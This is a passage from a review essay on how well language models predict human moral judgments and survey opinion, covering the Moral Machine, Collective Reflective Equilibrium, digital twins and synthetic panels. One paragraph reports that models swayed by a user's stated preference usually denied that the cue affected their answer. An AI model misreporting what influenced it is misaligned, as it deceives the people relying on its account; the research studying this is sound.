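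"Equal treatment" doesn't specify what a car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore replaced it with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They gave these options to 102 people, and staying on course was the most popular of the three. The table shows how many people chose to ignore each feature.

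| Feature | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The second sample is small, and the studies differ in more than their wording. Still, most people fairly clearly want a car to ignore gender and status. A model trained on the Moral Machine's forced choices could accurately predict further forced choices and still mislead a policymaker about whether people want gender and status to count. The kidney survey has the same weakness.

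The public's view on age is much less clear. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% of participants wanted to treat children and elderly people equally, but in Paulo and colleagues' study most preferred to save the child. People may not have a settled opinion that every method would reveal. In that case, a prediction of "the public's view on age" would mean little without the exact question.

### Screening public preferences against ethical theories

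Savulescu and colleagues want policymakers to consider public preferences without simply obeying them. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises both until they fit together. In their version, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), the judgments come from the public, and the aim is a policy that people with different moral theories can accept.

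Researchers first screen the data by checking that the sample represents the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that irrelevant changes in wording don't alter the answers. Where they can, they also use people's behavior to correct their stated preferences. Deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with ethical theories and professional guidelines. Citizens' juries can begin this work, and policymakers continue it with experts and members of the public. A preference gains support with each reasonable theory it fits, and deliberators reject it if it conflicts with most of them. The resulting policy still has to go through the ordinary democratic process.

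Savulescu and colleagues test this with three theories. Their version of Kantian ethics forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being. Under contractualism, it is the one people would make if they didn't know which person in the dilemma they would be. They also consider disability, which the Moral Machine did not test, because an earlier study found that people gave priority to non-disabled people.

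| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Save the young over the old | Against | For | Probably for | Deliberate further; perhaps count only large differences |
| Save non-disabled people over disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for very severe disability | Deliberate further and gather evidence |

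CREP deals well with the worst prejudices, because no majority, however large, could use it to put one sex or ethnic group first. It also gives the public real influence where moral theories conflict, so a policy need not depend on the theory one philosopher prefers.

The screening is less convincing. Savulescu and colleagues judge the Moral Machine's data to be fairly robust, partly because users who only saw pictures gave similar answers to those who also read descriptions. But both groups faced the same forced choice, and Bigman and Gray's results suggest that adding a third option changes answers far more than adding descriptions does. Correcting people's judgments to fit their behaviour can also backfire. People who think that cars should save the most lives would rather buy one that protects them, so a correction based on their purchases would replace a moral judgment with self-interest.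 Savulescu and colleagues themselves don't want the market to decide how cars behave.

Comparing public preferences with moral theories has problems too, because somebody has to decide which theories are reasonable and how to count them. On age, two theories lean one way and the Kantian view the other. But Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people who didn't know who they would be often made the same choices as utilitarians. If the two theories tend to agree anyway, their agreement on age is weaker support than it looks. German lawmakers also couldn't treat the Kantian view as one vote among three, since the constitutional court's reasoning is close to it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that CREP has no set procedure for preferences that some theories support and others reject, and they leave such cases to deliberation.

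CREP does not refute Singer either, because it assumes that intuitions can justify moral views. Most moral philosophers accept that assumption, but Singer does not. A reader who agrees with Singer could still accept Savulescu and colleagues' argument from democratic legitimacy, but that argument does not extend to AI predictions of public judgment, because predicting people's judgments does not give them a say in policy.

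*Ethics of AI in Medicine* recommends the same approach for deciding which values to build into medical AI. If a hospital followed it but replaced the initial survey with a model's predictions, staff would find the predictions hard to screen. They could reword a question many times and get the same answer from a language model, but this would not show that people's answers were equally stable. Savulescu and colleagues give public attitudes the most weight where reasonable theories disagree. A wrong prediction could therefore do the most damage on a question like age, where people's answers vary a good deal with the options they are given.

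## How closely do models match average moral judgments?

Published results vary widely on how well language models match the average person's moral judgment. Differences in the models' age and size explain some of this variation, but which test cases researchers choose and how they score the answers matter at least as much.

### Correlation and agreement

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports a much-debated result based on 464 short scenarios, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space, from five papers with existing human ratings. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 (version text-davinci-003) 16 other scenarios, then had it rate each of the 464 from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral).

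The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. For one of the five sets, the researchers also compared the model with each gender and age group separately, and every correlation was above 0.93.

GPT-3.5 did not always match people's judgments. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suspect that the model does worse when moral considerations conflict, as team loyalty and good sportsmanship may. If so, a hospital has reason to worry, because every triage rule involves such a conflict. Dillion and colleagues call their finding "just one anecdote" and suggest that moral scenarios may be unusually easy for a model, since the wording often makes clear who meant harm and who suffered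 it.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a less favourable test, led by Matthew Grizzard. His team compared ratings of 60 situations by the same version of GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the ChatGPT and human ratings clearly differed on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

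The models also gave fewer distinct scores across the 60 situations. One used only nine and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, since an average over many people rarely lands on a round number. But when a model gives two acts the same score, we can't use its scores to tell which act people mind more.

Both results can hold because correlation ignores some kinds of error. Suppose people rate five acts, and a model's rating is always two points higher:

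| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −2 |
| B | −3 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 4 |

The correlation is exactly 1. The mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, is 2 points on a nine-point scale. Act C has moved from wrong to acceptable. Multiplying every rating by the same positive number would also leave the correlation at 1, and the errors Grizzard's team found look more like this kind of stretching.

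If a hospital only wants to know which of five draft rules will upset residents most, it needs a model that ranks the rules correctly, so a high correlation with human ratings is encouraging. If it wants to know whether residents would accept a particular rule, the predicted rating also needs to be close to the actual average. Even an accurate average may not be enough, because a rule that half the residents rate 4 and the other half rate −4 has the same average as one that leaves everybody indifferent.

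One remedy is to ask the model directly how much people disagree. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the spread of human answers, or the share of people who would give each answer. This came closer to the real range of opinion than the common method of asking the same question many times and counting the replies.

### When a small change in wording changes the meaning

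*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Schröder and colleagues, tests whether models respond to a scenario's meaning or to how familiar its wording is. The researchers took 30 of the scenarios Dillion and colleagues used in 2023 and reworded each one slightly so that its meaning changed. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded set. Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on psychology experiments.

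On the original wording, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the new wording, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. When a scenario's meaning changed, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. The table shows some of the worst cases.

| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
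|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win / running in it to win | −2.5 / 1.2 | −3.8 / −3.9 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error, calculated from the published ratings, was about 0.9 points on the original scenarios, despite a correlation of 0.99, and about 2.8 on the reworded ones. The model's rating and the average human rating were on opposite sides of zero for eight of the 30 reworded scenarios and none of the originals.

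Schröder and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what models learn from text. A model should do well on sentences that resemble its training data, but it may not do well on sentences that are similar only in meaning. A new experiment or policy is often worth testing because it differs from what came before.

In their 2026 paper, Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. The researchers therefore had people rate how confusing the scenarios were, and found that models matched human judgments better on clear ones. They also wrote 72 new variants, recruited 727 people to judge them alongside 72 originals, and included GPT-5 among the models.

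The objection is fair for the mosquito example, but the idea of running a marathon to win is clear, so confusing wording can explain only part of the failure. The models' age may explain more. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and Dillion and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are less sensitive to surface changes in a prompt.

The study also found that the models could estimate fairly well how much people would disagree about a scenario, but were poor at estimating their own errors. A hospital that wants to use only the reliable predictions therefore can't simply ask a model which ones they are.

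### Language models in the Moral Machine

In a different test, the Moral Machine experiment, a model has to choose whom a driverless car should spare. Takemoto first ran it on language models in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended it to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), and most of these models judged 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each.

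They calculated the AMCE of each of the nine features for every model, then measured how far these values were from the human ones. If m₁ to m₉ are a model's values and h₁ to h₉ are the human values, the distance is:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model that missed every human value by 0.3 would have a distance of 0.9. An error of 0.3 means the model spares a group about 15 percentage points too often or too rarely.

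As a baseline for these distances, a model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero for every feature, which puts it about 1.1 from the human values. This is a rough calculation from the rounded figures that Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto report. The other distances in the table are theirs.

| Model | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023–2024 versions) | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70B | 0.7–0.8 |
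| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9–1.0 |
| Random choice | about 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.0 |

By this measure, many well-known models were only slightly closer to people than a coin, and some were further away. That is partly because the distance treats an exaggerated preference as harshly as a preference in the wrong direction. GPT-4 leaned the same way as people on nearly every feature, but it went too far. It had an AMCE above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing the larger group, while the human figures were about 0.6. In other words, GPT-4 made these choices at least 95% of the time and people made them about 80% of the time. A policymaker who saw only GPT-4's answers would learn which side most people were on but would badly underestimate the minority. Kidney allocation shows a similar pattern, with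 models expressing little of the indecision that people do, as Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?*

Some of the models' preferences were also weaker than people's or reversed. GPT-4o had an AMCE of 0.2 for sparing the young, compared with 0.5 for people, and it slightly favoured large people over fit ones. Newer versions were not reliably closer to human judgments. The distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

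Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, looked for a more general pattern in 75 model configurations. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The size of the commercial models had to be estimated. Distance fell as size (S) grew, roughly according to this rule:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

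Under this rule, the distance for a model ten times as large is about 21% smaller (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size statistically accounted for half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models. Release date made no detectable difference after Takemoto adjusted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend would be hard to detect.

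### Labels, order and hints

These distances are meaningful only if a model has fairly stable preferences, and there is reason to doubt this. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all of Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

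Oh and Demberg checked how Takemoto's 2024 study had generated its scenarios and found that the options were unbalanced. When a scenario set a larger group against a smaller one, for example, sparing the larger group was Case 1 about three times in four. A model that always answered "Case 1" should show no preferences, but in this study it would have appeared to favor saving more lives. Both later Moral Machine studies build on the 2024 procedure, so the same flaw may affect their distances. It would matter most for small models, which are the most prone to choosing by label, so it could also distort the scaling pattern.

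Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tried 16 versions of the prompt that should not change the answer. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of scenarios. Its answers were more stable where preferences were strong. They changed 16% of the time on average when two groups differed only in species, compared with 70% when they differed only in gender. An unstable answer about gender may mean that the model has no preference, which is what most people say they want from a car, but a single run would not reveal this.

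More recent models still respond to small cues. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death. They added a short cue, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save one group. Cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, whereas repeating the original question shifted them by about one.

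In 18% of the cases with a clear effect, the cue pushed the model the other way. When Blandfort and colleagues asked about a sample of these reversals, the model usually identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference. Reasoning before answering weakened the effect of users' preferences and emotional appeals, but strengthened the effect of examples.

Some of the cues would be legitimate evidence for a prediction. If the prompt mentions a survey in which people preferred one group, a model that predicts public opinion should take it into account. The user's own preference isn't that kind of evidence, but hospital staff could easily reveal theirs by describing a draft rule as the one the committee favours. They could not correct for this afterwards without knowing which way it had moved the answer.

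### Do more capable models come closer?

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite of the scaling study. Kirgis used moral foundations theory, which traces moral intuitions to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Twenty-one models rated how wrong each of 116 acts was, from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative US sample. In one of the loyalty cases, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

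The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as people. But on average they were harsher than people on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on loyalty, authority and sanctity, with the largest gap on loyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on one set of questions and one human sample.

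The two studies' results may differ partly because they tested different ranges of models. Takemoto's included models with fewer than a billion parameters, which may be too small to follow the scenario at all, so increasing size brings large gains. Kirgis mostly tested large commercial models that could all understand a one-sentence description. Among these, differences in what developers reward during training may matter more than size. Kirgis suggests, for example, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, though he can't show that this caused the gap. The Moral Machine results for OpenAI's models fit his pattern, since GPT-4o's judgments were further from people's than GPT-4's were. The studies also compared models with different groups of people, as the Moral Machine's volunteers came from all over the world and were mostly young men.

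Tests of models from 2026 are inconclusive. In *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), the economist Alvin Roth quotes a study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. GPT-4 consistently chose the best overall outcome, and mostly continued to do so when instructed to follow moral duties instead. Llama 4 Scout had a similar bias.

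*Rating the Raters* (2026) covers a related task, rating online comments for hate speech, with 33 models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 5,990 comments, the models' combined scores ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scores did (rank correlation 0.92). But the severity of a model's ratings correlated with its capability (0.52). A hospital that upgraded its model could therefore get different predictions even if local opinion had not changed.

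A model can also reach the same verdict as people on different grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), most models closely matched human annotators' majority verdict, and several agreed with it on more than 90% of everyday moral cases. Agreement was lower on questions of justice, at 73% for two of the open models. When annotators and models had to pick the moral grounds for their verdicts, their choices diverged. A model could therefore predict an objection correctly and still give staff the wrong reason for it.

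Most of these studies ask a model for its own verdict rather than for a prediction of what people would say. A model might be able to predict that people care about loyalty even if its own ratings give loyalty little weight. The results may therefore underestimate how well the same models could predict people's moral judgments. But they also give reason not to treat a chatbot's own view of whether a policy is acceptable as a forecast of public opinion.

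### Test questions that the model has already seen

A high correlation between a language model's moral ratings and people's could partly reflect memorization. The scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used in 2023 came from published papers, some of which also reported people's ratings, and these may have been in the model's training data. Developers rarely disclose their training text, so outsiders usually can't look up whether it included those ratings.

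Dillion and colleagues checked for this and concluded that GPT-3.5 had not merely memorised the scenarios. Such checks are better at detecting exact copies than at ruling out help from similar text. A model trained on many discussions of cheating in exams, for example, may find a new case easy to judge. The sharp drop in Schröder and colleagues' test is what one would expect if familiar wording had helped. Outside moral psychology, Lehr and colleagues (2024) similarly found that ChatGPT could simulate known research results but had little success in predicting highly novel data.

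Takemoto argues that memory can't explain the Moral Machine results, because the software combines nine features into so many scenarios that a model is unlikely to have seen any particular one. That rules out simple copying, but a model that had read about the experiment's famous main findings could apply them to new scenarios. However, GPT-4o probably wouldn't have given so little weight to youth if it were just repeating what it had read.

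If people have written a great deal about a moral question, a model may have learned what they think about it, which is what a user wants. But its score on familiar cases could make it look more accurate than it will be on a new triage rule. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, report that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

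A better test uses human answers first published after the model's training ended. Dillion and colleagues' 2026 study used 38 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries. The data came out in August 2025, after the training cutoffs of the two models they tested on it, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. A hospital could run a small version of this test by asking a few hundred residents about its draft rules and comparing their answers with the model's predictions.

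### Why researchers would still need people

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that better models would not remove the need for human answers. If a model gives a surprising verdict on a new kind of case, people might judge the case the same way, or an irrelevant detail of the prompt might have caused the verdict. Nobody can tell which without asking people, and surprising verdicts are the ones researchers most want to know about.

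Their other main argument is that moral views change. A model learns from text written up to a certain date, so it reflects past opinion. Harding and colleagues point to American attitudes toward LGBT issues, which shifted quickly in the 2000s. Even if a model was accurate when it was trained, someone would have to keep checking whether people still agreed with it.

Surprising cases are a strong argument against replacing people with models, but a good record on many cases that were new to a model would still be some reason to trust its next answer. Surveys also go out of date, and officials still use last year's. People are needed to establish the model's record and keep it current, but that may take far fewer people than asking about every case.

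Dillion and colleagues proposed less than their title suggests. They wrote in 2023 that models would probably never fully replace participants, and that researchers should let a model's answers change their expectations only slightly. Harding and colleagues accept this. They say that if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as good, that is a little reassurance that some people would too. But they add that many sources can offer such reassurance without counting as experimental data.

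The remaining dispute is over Dillion and colleagues' proposal to use models in pilots, in which researchers try out questions before the main study. Harding and colleagues object that researchers often run a pilot to find out whether participants misunderstand a question, and that a model, which is built to process text, won't struggle where people do. The 2026 results weaken this objection, because models could predict which scenarios people would find confusing, and they don't have to be confused themselves to do that. Schröder and colleagues advise against using models as participants but accept them for pilot testing, provided that researchers vary the prompts, try several models and check the output against some human answers.

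## Whose judgments do the models get wrong?

A model can match the average person's moral judgment and still misrepresent the people who disagree. Their views may matter more to a hospital than the average view, because a triage rule that most residents like may be intolerable to the patients it would leave worse off.

Suppose a draft rule would move patients with severe disabilities down the queue for ventilators. The hospital asks residents what they think of it, on a scale from 1 (strongly object) to 5 (strongly support). It also puts the question to a panel of synthetic respondents. These figures are invented:

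| Answer | Residents | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly object | 15% | 2% |
| 2, object | 10% | 8% |
| 3, neutral | 15% | 40% |
| 4, support | 40% | 48% |
| 5, strongly support | 20% | 2% |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The averages are identical, but most of the strong objectors are missing from the simulated panel. If staff discussed the rule with 20 randomly chosen residents, there would be a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that at least one objected strongly. With 20 members of the simulated panel, the chance would be 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). In a city of 200,000 adults, the panel would undercount strong objectors by 26,000, many of whom might be disabled.

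This kind of loss is especially serious in ethics review, where the reasons for an objection matter as well as the number of objectors. A woman who explains that the rule treats her life as worth less than her neighbour's gives the hospital a reason to reconsider the rule, no matter how many people support it.

### Larger errors for some groups

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI-generated survey data from digital twins of real people could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences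 between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Either tendency could mislead a hospital. If nearly all the simulated older residents back a rule, staff will see little point in looking for real ones who object. If the panel greatly exaggerates the disagreement between Black and white residents, staff may write the rule around a conflict that hardly exists.

Pew would have found it awkward if the twins had worked well, because it surveys only real people and does not use AI to model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). That stake is a reason to look for other evidence, though not to dismiss Pew's.

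Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human panels, has a more direct commercial interest. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites a test Verasight ran with G. Elliott Morris on approval of President Trump and voting intentions. The overall results were wrong by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents it reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump. Errors were larger still for smaller groups.

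Part of the error for small groups may come from the human survey. If a poll includes only 100 people from some group and half of them approve of the president, that figure has a standard error of 5 points, so a 4-point gap between poll and model could easily be sampling error. A 15-point gap is harder to explain this way, unless the group was much smaller.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used persona prompting to compare three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on topics including health, crime, education and values. Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These people often have the least chance of being heard in other ways. People with low incomes also tend to be in worse health, so a triage rule is more likely to affect them.

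Ratto also found that the models' predictions for groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Suppose a town has equal numbers of older and younger residents, and 50% of the older ones and 60% of the younger ones support a rule. The average is 55%, which is 5 points off for each group. A model that predicts 40% for older residents and 75% for younger ones correctly shows more support among the younger group, but it misses by 10 and 15 points.

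This is a demanding comparison, because nobody can know the survey's average without running the survey. It doesn't show that a hospital with no survey would do better by ignoring the model. But it does count against a common plan, which is to run a survey too small to break down by group and have a model estimate each group's judgments. On Ratto's figures, the hospital would usually have done better by assuming that the groups agreed.

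The models can also be less accurate for some countries than for others. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a student dissertation from the London School of Economics, compared the answers of 600 people in the United States and Egypt with simulated answers from GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The simulations reproduced overall patterns of approval but matched individuals poorly, and they did considerably worse for Egypt. The amount of detail in the prompt made little difference, so a hospital that serves many recent immigrants probably couldn't solve the problem by writing longer personas.

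### Differences that grow, shrink or change direction

Other tests found that models understated the differences between groups instead of exaggerating them, so a hospital can't rely on shrinking the predicted differences by a fixed amount. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a system called THESEUS whose predictions for every political group were too close to an even split. They were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the population overall.

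The overall figure was better because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If a model puts Democrats 12 points too high on a question and an equal number of Republicans 12 points too low, its total for the two parties is exactly right. A hospital that checked only the total would conclude that the model was accurate.

Ratto's results suggest that Pew and Verasight may both be right about the models and questions they tested. Depending on the topic, the models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. On some questions about access to services and other everyday experiences, the models missed differences the surveys found.

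That last error could have serious consequences in a consultation about health care. Residents who have struggled to see a doctor may object to a rule that favours patients whose illness was caught early, since they know how easily a patient can miss out on an early diagnosis. A model that treats everybody as having the same experience of the health service has no basis for predicting this objection.

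Some errors reverse a difference. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for political campaigners by Allen Porter, cites a comparison of synthetic answers with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The comparison found that 48% of the relationships estimated from synthetic data differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those, or about one in seven of all the relationships, ran in the opposite direction. At the hospital, a model with such an error might predict most opposition from religious residents when secular residents are the ones who object. Staff who used the prediction to decide whom to visit would visit the wrong people.

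### Do detailed twins capture individuals?

If simple personas go wrong mainly because they lack detail, digital twins should do much better. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, which they later retitled *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*.

Their participants came from a US panel and had each already answered 500 questions about personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and other topics, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 and told it to respond as that person. They then ran 19 further studies with both the people and the model's simulations of them, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Many of these studies were new or unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned their results in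 training.

For each outcome, they calculated accuracy from the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance / range of the scale)

The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. On a scale from 1 to 7, which has a range of 6, that would mean missing by about 1.5 points on average. When people in the same panel answered some earlier questions twice, their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 0.817. The twins were not as close to that level as the two numbers may suggest, because random answers would have scored 0.629. Personas with only 14 demographic facts also did about as well as the full twins.

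Peng and colleagues found that the correlation between people's answers and those of their digital twins was only about 0.20 on average. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, because the two studies measured different things. Dillion and colleagues compared scenarios, so their correlation is high if a model predicts that people condemn theft more than rudeness. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question. A model may correctly predict that nearly everyone condemns theft but fail to predict which residents would excuse a parent who steals food.

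The extra detail did help tell people apart. On one measure, feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographic facts alone to 0.56 with the full set of answers. Accuracy on that measure rose only from 0.89 to 0.91, because the simpler personas were already close to most people's answers.

The twins' errors about individuals might not matter to a hospital if they cancelled out across the population, but they didn't cancel out very well. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error expected from asking ten people, so for many questions a hospital could do about as well by asking ten randomly chosen residents.

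A larger simulated panel doesn't solve the problem either. Interviewing more people reduces the chance error in a poll. For a question that splits people evenly, going from 500 to 5,000 respondents cuts the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.7. When Verasight increased the number of THESEUS's simulated respondents by the same amount, the error only fell from 6.8 points to 6.7, because the extra respondents came from the same model and repeated its mistakes.

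The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with higher education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A hospital writing rules about when to withdraw a ventilator has particular reason to hear from devout people, some of whom may consider withdrawal a form of killing, but the twins would be less reliable for them than for occasional churchgoers.

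In the retitled version, the researchers group the twins' errors into five distortions. The twins stereotype people, don't distinguish individuals enough, represent some groups better than others, show ideological biases, and answer more rationally than people do. The last could matter for pre-testing a consultation document, because a twin that answers as if calmly weighing every option is a poor guide to how a frightened relative would read it.

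### Why dissent disappears

One likely cause is that many set-ups require a single answer, and the model gives the most probable one. Suppose 55% of older residents and 45% of younger residents support a rule, and the model's probabilities match these figures exactly. If it always gives the most likely answer for a person's age group, it will report that all older residents support the rule and all younger ones oppose it. This inflates the gap between the groups from 10 points to 100 and hides the disagreement within each group. It could explain both tendencies that Pew found, even if the model had learned nothing false about either group.

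Peng and colleagues got their best results with the temperature setting at zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time. A higher temperature lets less likely answers through. Asking the model to estimate the share of people who would give each answer, as Dillion and colleagues did in 2026, avoids the problem more directly. Both remedies work only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. If it has wrongly learned that only 2% of a group would object strongly, staff can't correct that figure by asking more times.

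A model could learn the wrong probabilities for a group's judgments because text about the group differs from text by its members. People with severe disabilities may write less than the doctors, relatives, charities and journalists who write about them, and much of what they write doesn't mention their disability. A model prompted to answer as a disabled person may therefore draw on what outsiders suppose such a person thinks. Outsiders may suppose, for example, that life on a home ventilator is barely worth living. A simulated panel that reflects this assumption could accept a rule that actual ventilator users would find insulting.

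Developers also train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, which probably narrows the range of their answers further. A resident might say that drinkers brought their illness on themselves and deserve no help. A chatbot playing that resident may soften this into a remark about balancing responsibility and compassion. The hospital would then miss a prejudice it might have to confront, and the same softening could also hide justified anger.

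The training may also make a model less likely to answer "don't know". In Verasight's 2025 test, about 3% of people gave that answer, but even the best model almost never did. Uncommon answers to other questions can disappear too. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* marks a region on its chart for options that more than 5% of people chose but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents did. The invented objectors at the hospital, at 15% of people and 2% of the model's answers, would fall just outside that region.

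These explanations are plausible, but comparisons of finished survey answers can't distinguish between them, and the remedy depends on which one applies. If a hospital's panel looks unanimous only because of the temperature setting, a technician can quickly change the setting. If the model has learned an outsider's view of disabled people, the hospital needs to ask disabled people themselves.

### Where simulations do better

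Some tests have produced much better results. Porter describes a 2025 study of Chilean public opinion data in which synthetic answers matched people's very closely on some questions about trust. The human answers came from a probability sample, which selects people at random from the population, so the match was not limited to people who like filling in online surveys. But accuracy varied a lot between questions and demographic groups, and the researchers wanted more calibration and testing.

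The interview-based twins that Park and colleagues built also did well. Peng and colleagues report that, in the original study, these twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is how often twins match people's answers, divided by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again later. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time and their twins match them 68% of the time, the relative accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85%.

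This is a fair way to score a twin, since no model should have to be more consistent than the person it imitates. But it can make a weak twin look accurate. In Peng and colleagues' study, random answers would have had a relative accuracy of 77% (0.629 / 0.817), so a percentage of this kind is hard to interpret without the score for guessing. The two studies scored accuracy differently, however, so this figure doesn't mean that Park's twins were barely better than chance. Another concern is that the model's training data may have included reports of the General Social Survey's results, since the survey is well known.

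The twins in Peng and colleagues' study did better on social questions and measures of personality than on politics. A standard machine-learning method would have matched their correlations only if researchers had first put each new question to about 180 people. Skipping that step saves a lot of work for someone who needs to know roughly which people will differ on a question, though a hospital would first need hours of answers from each resident to build the twins.

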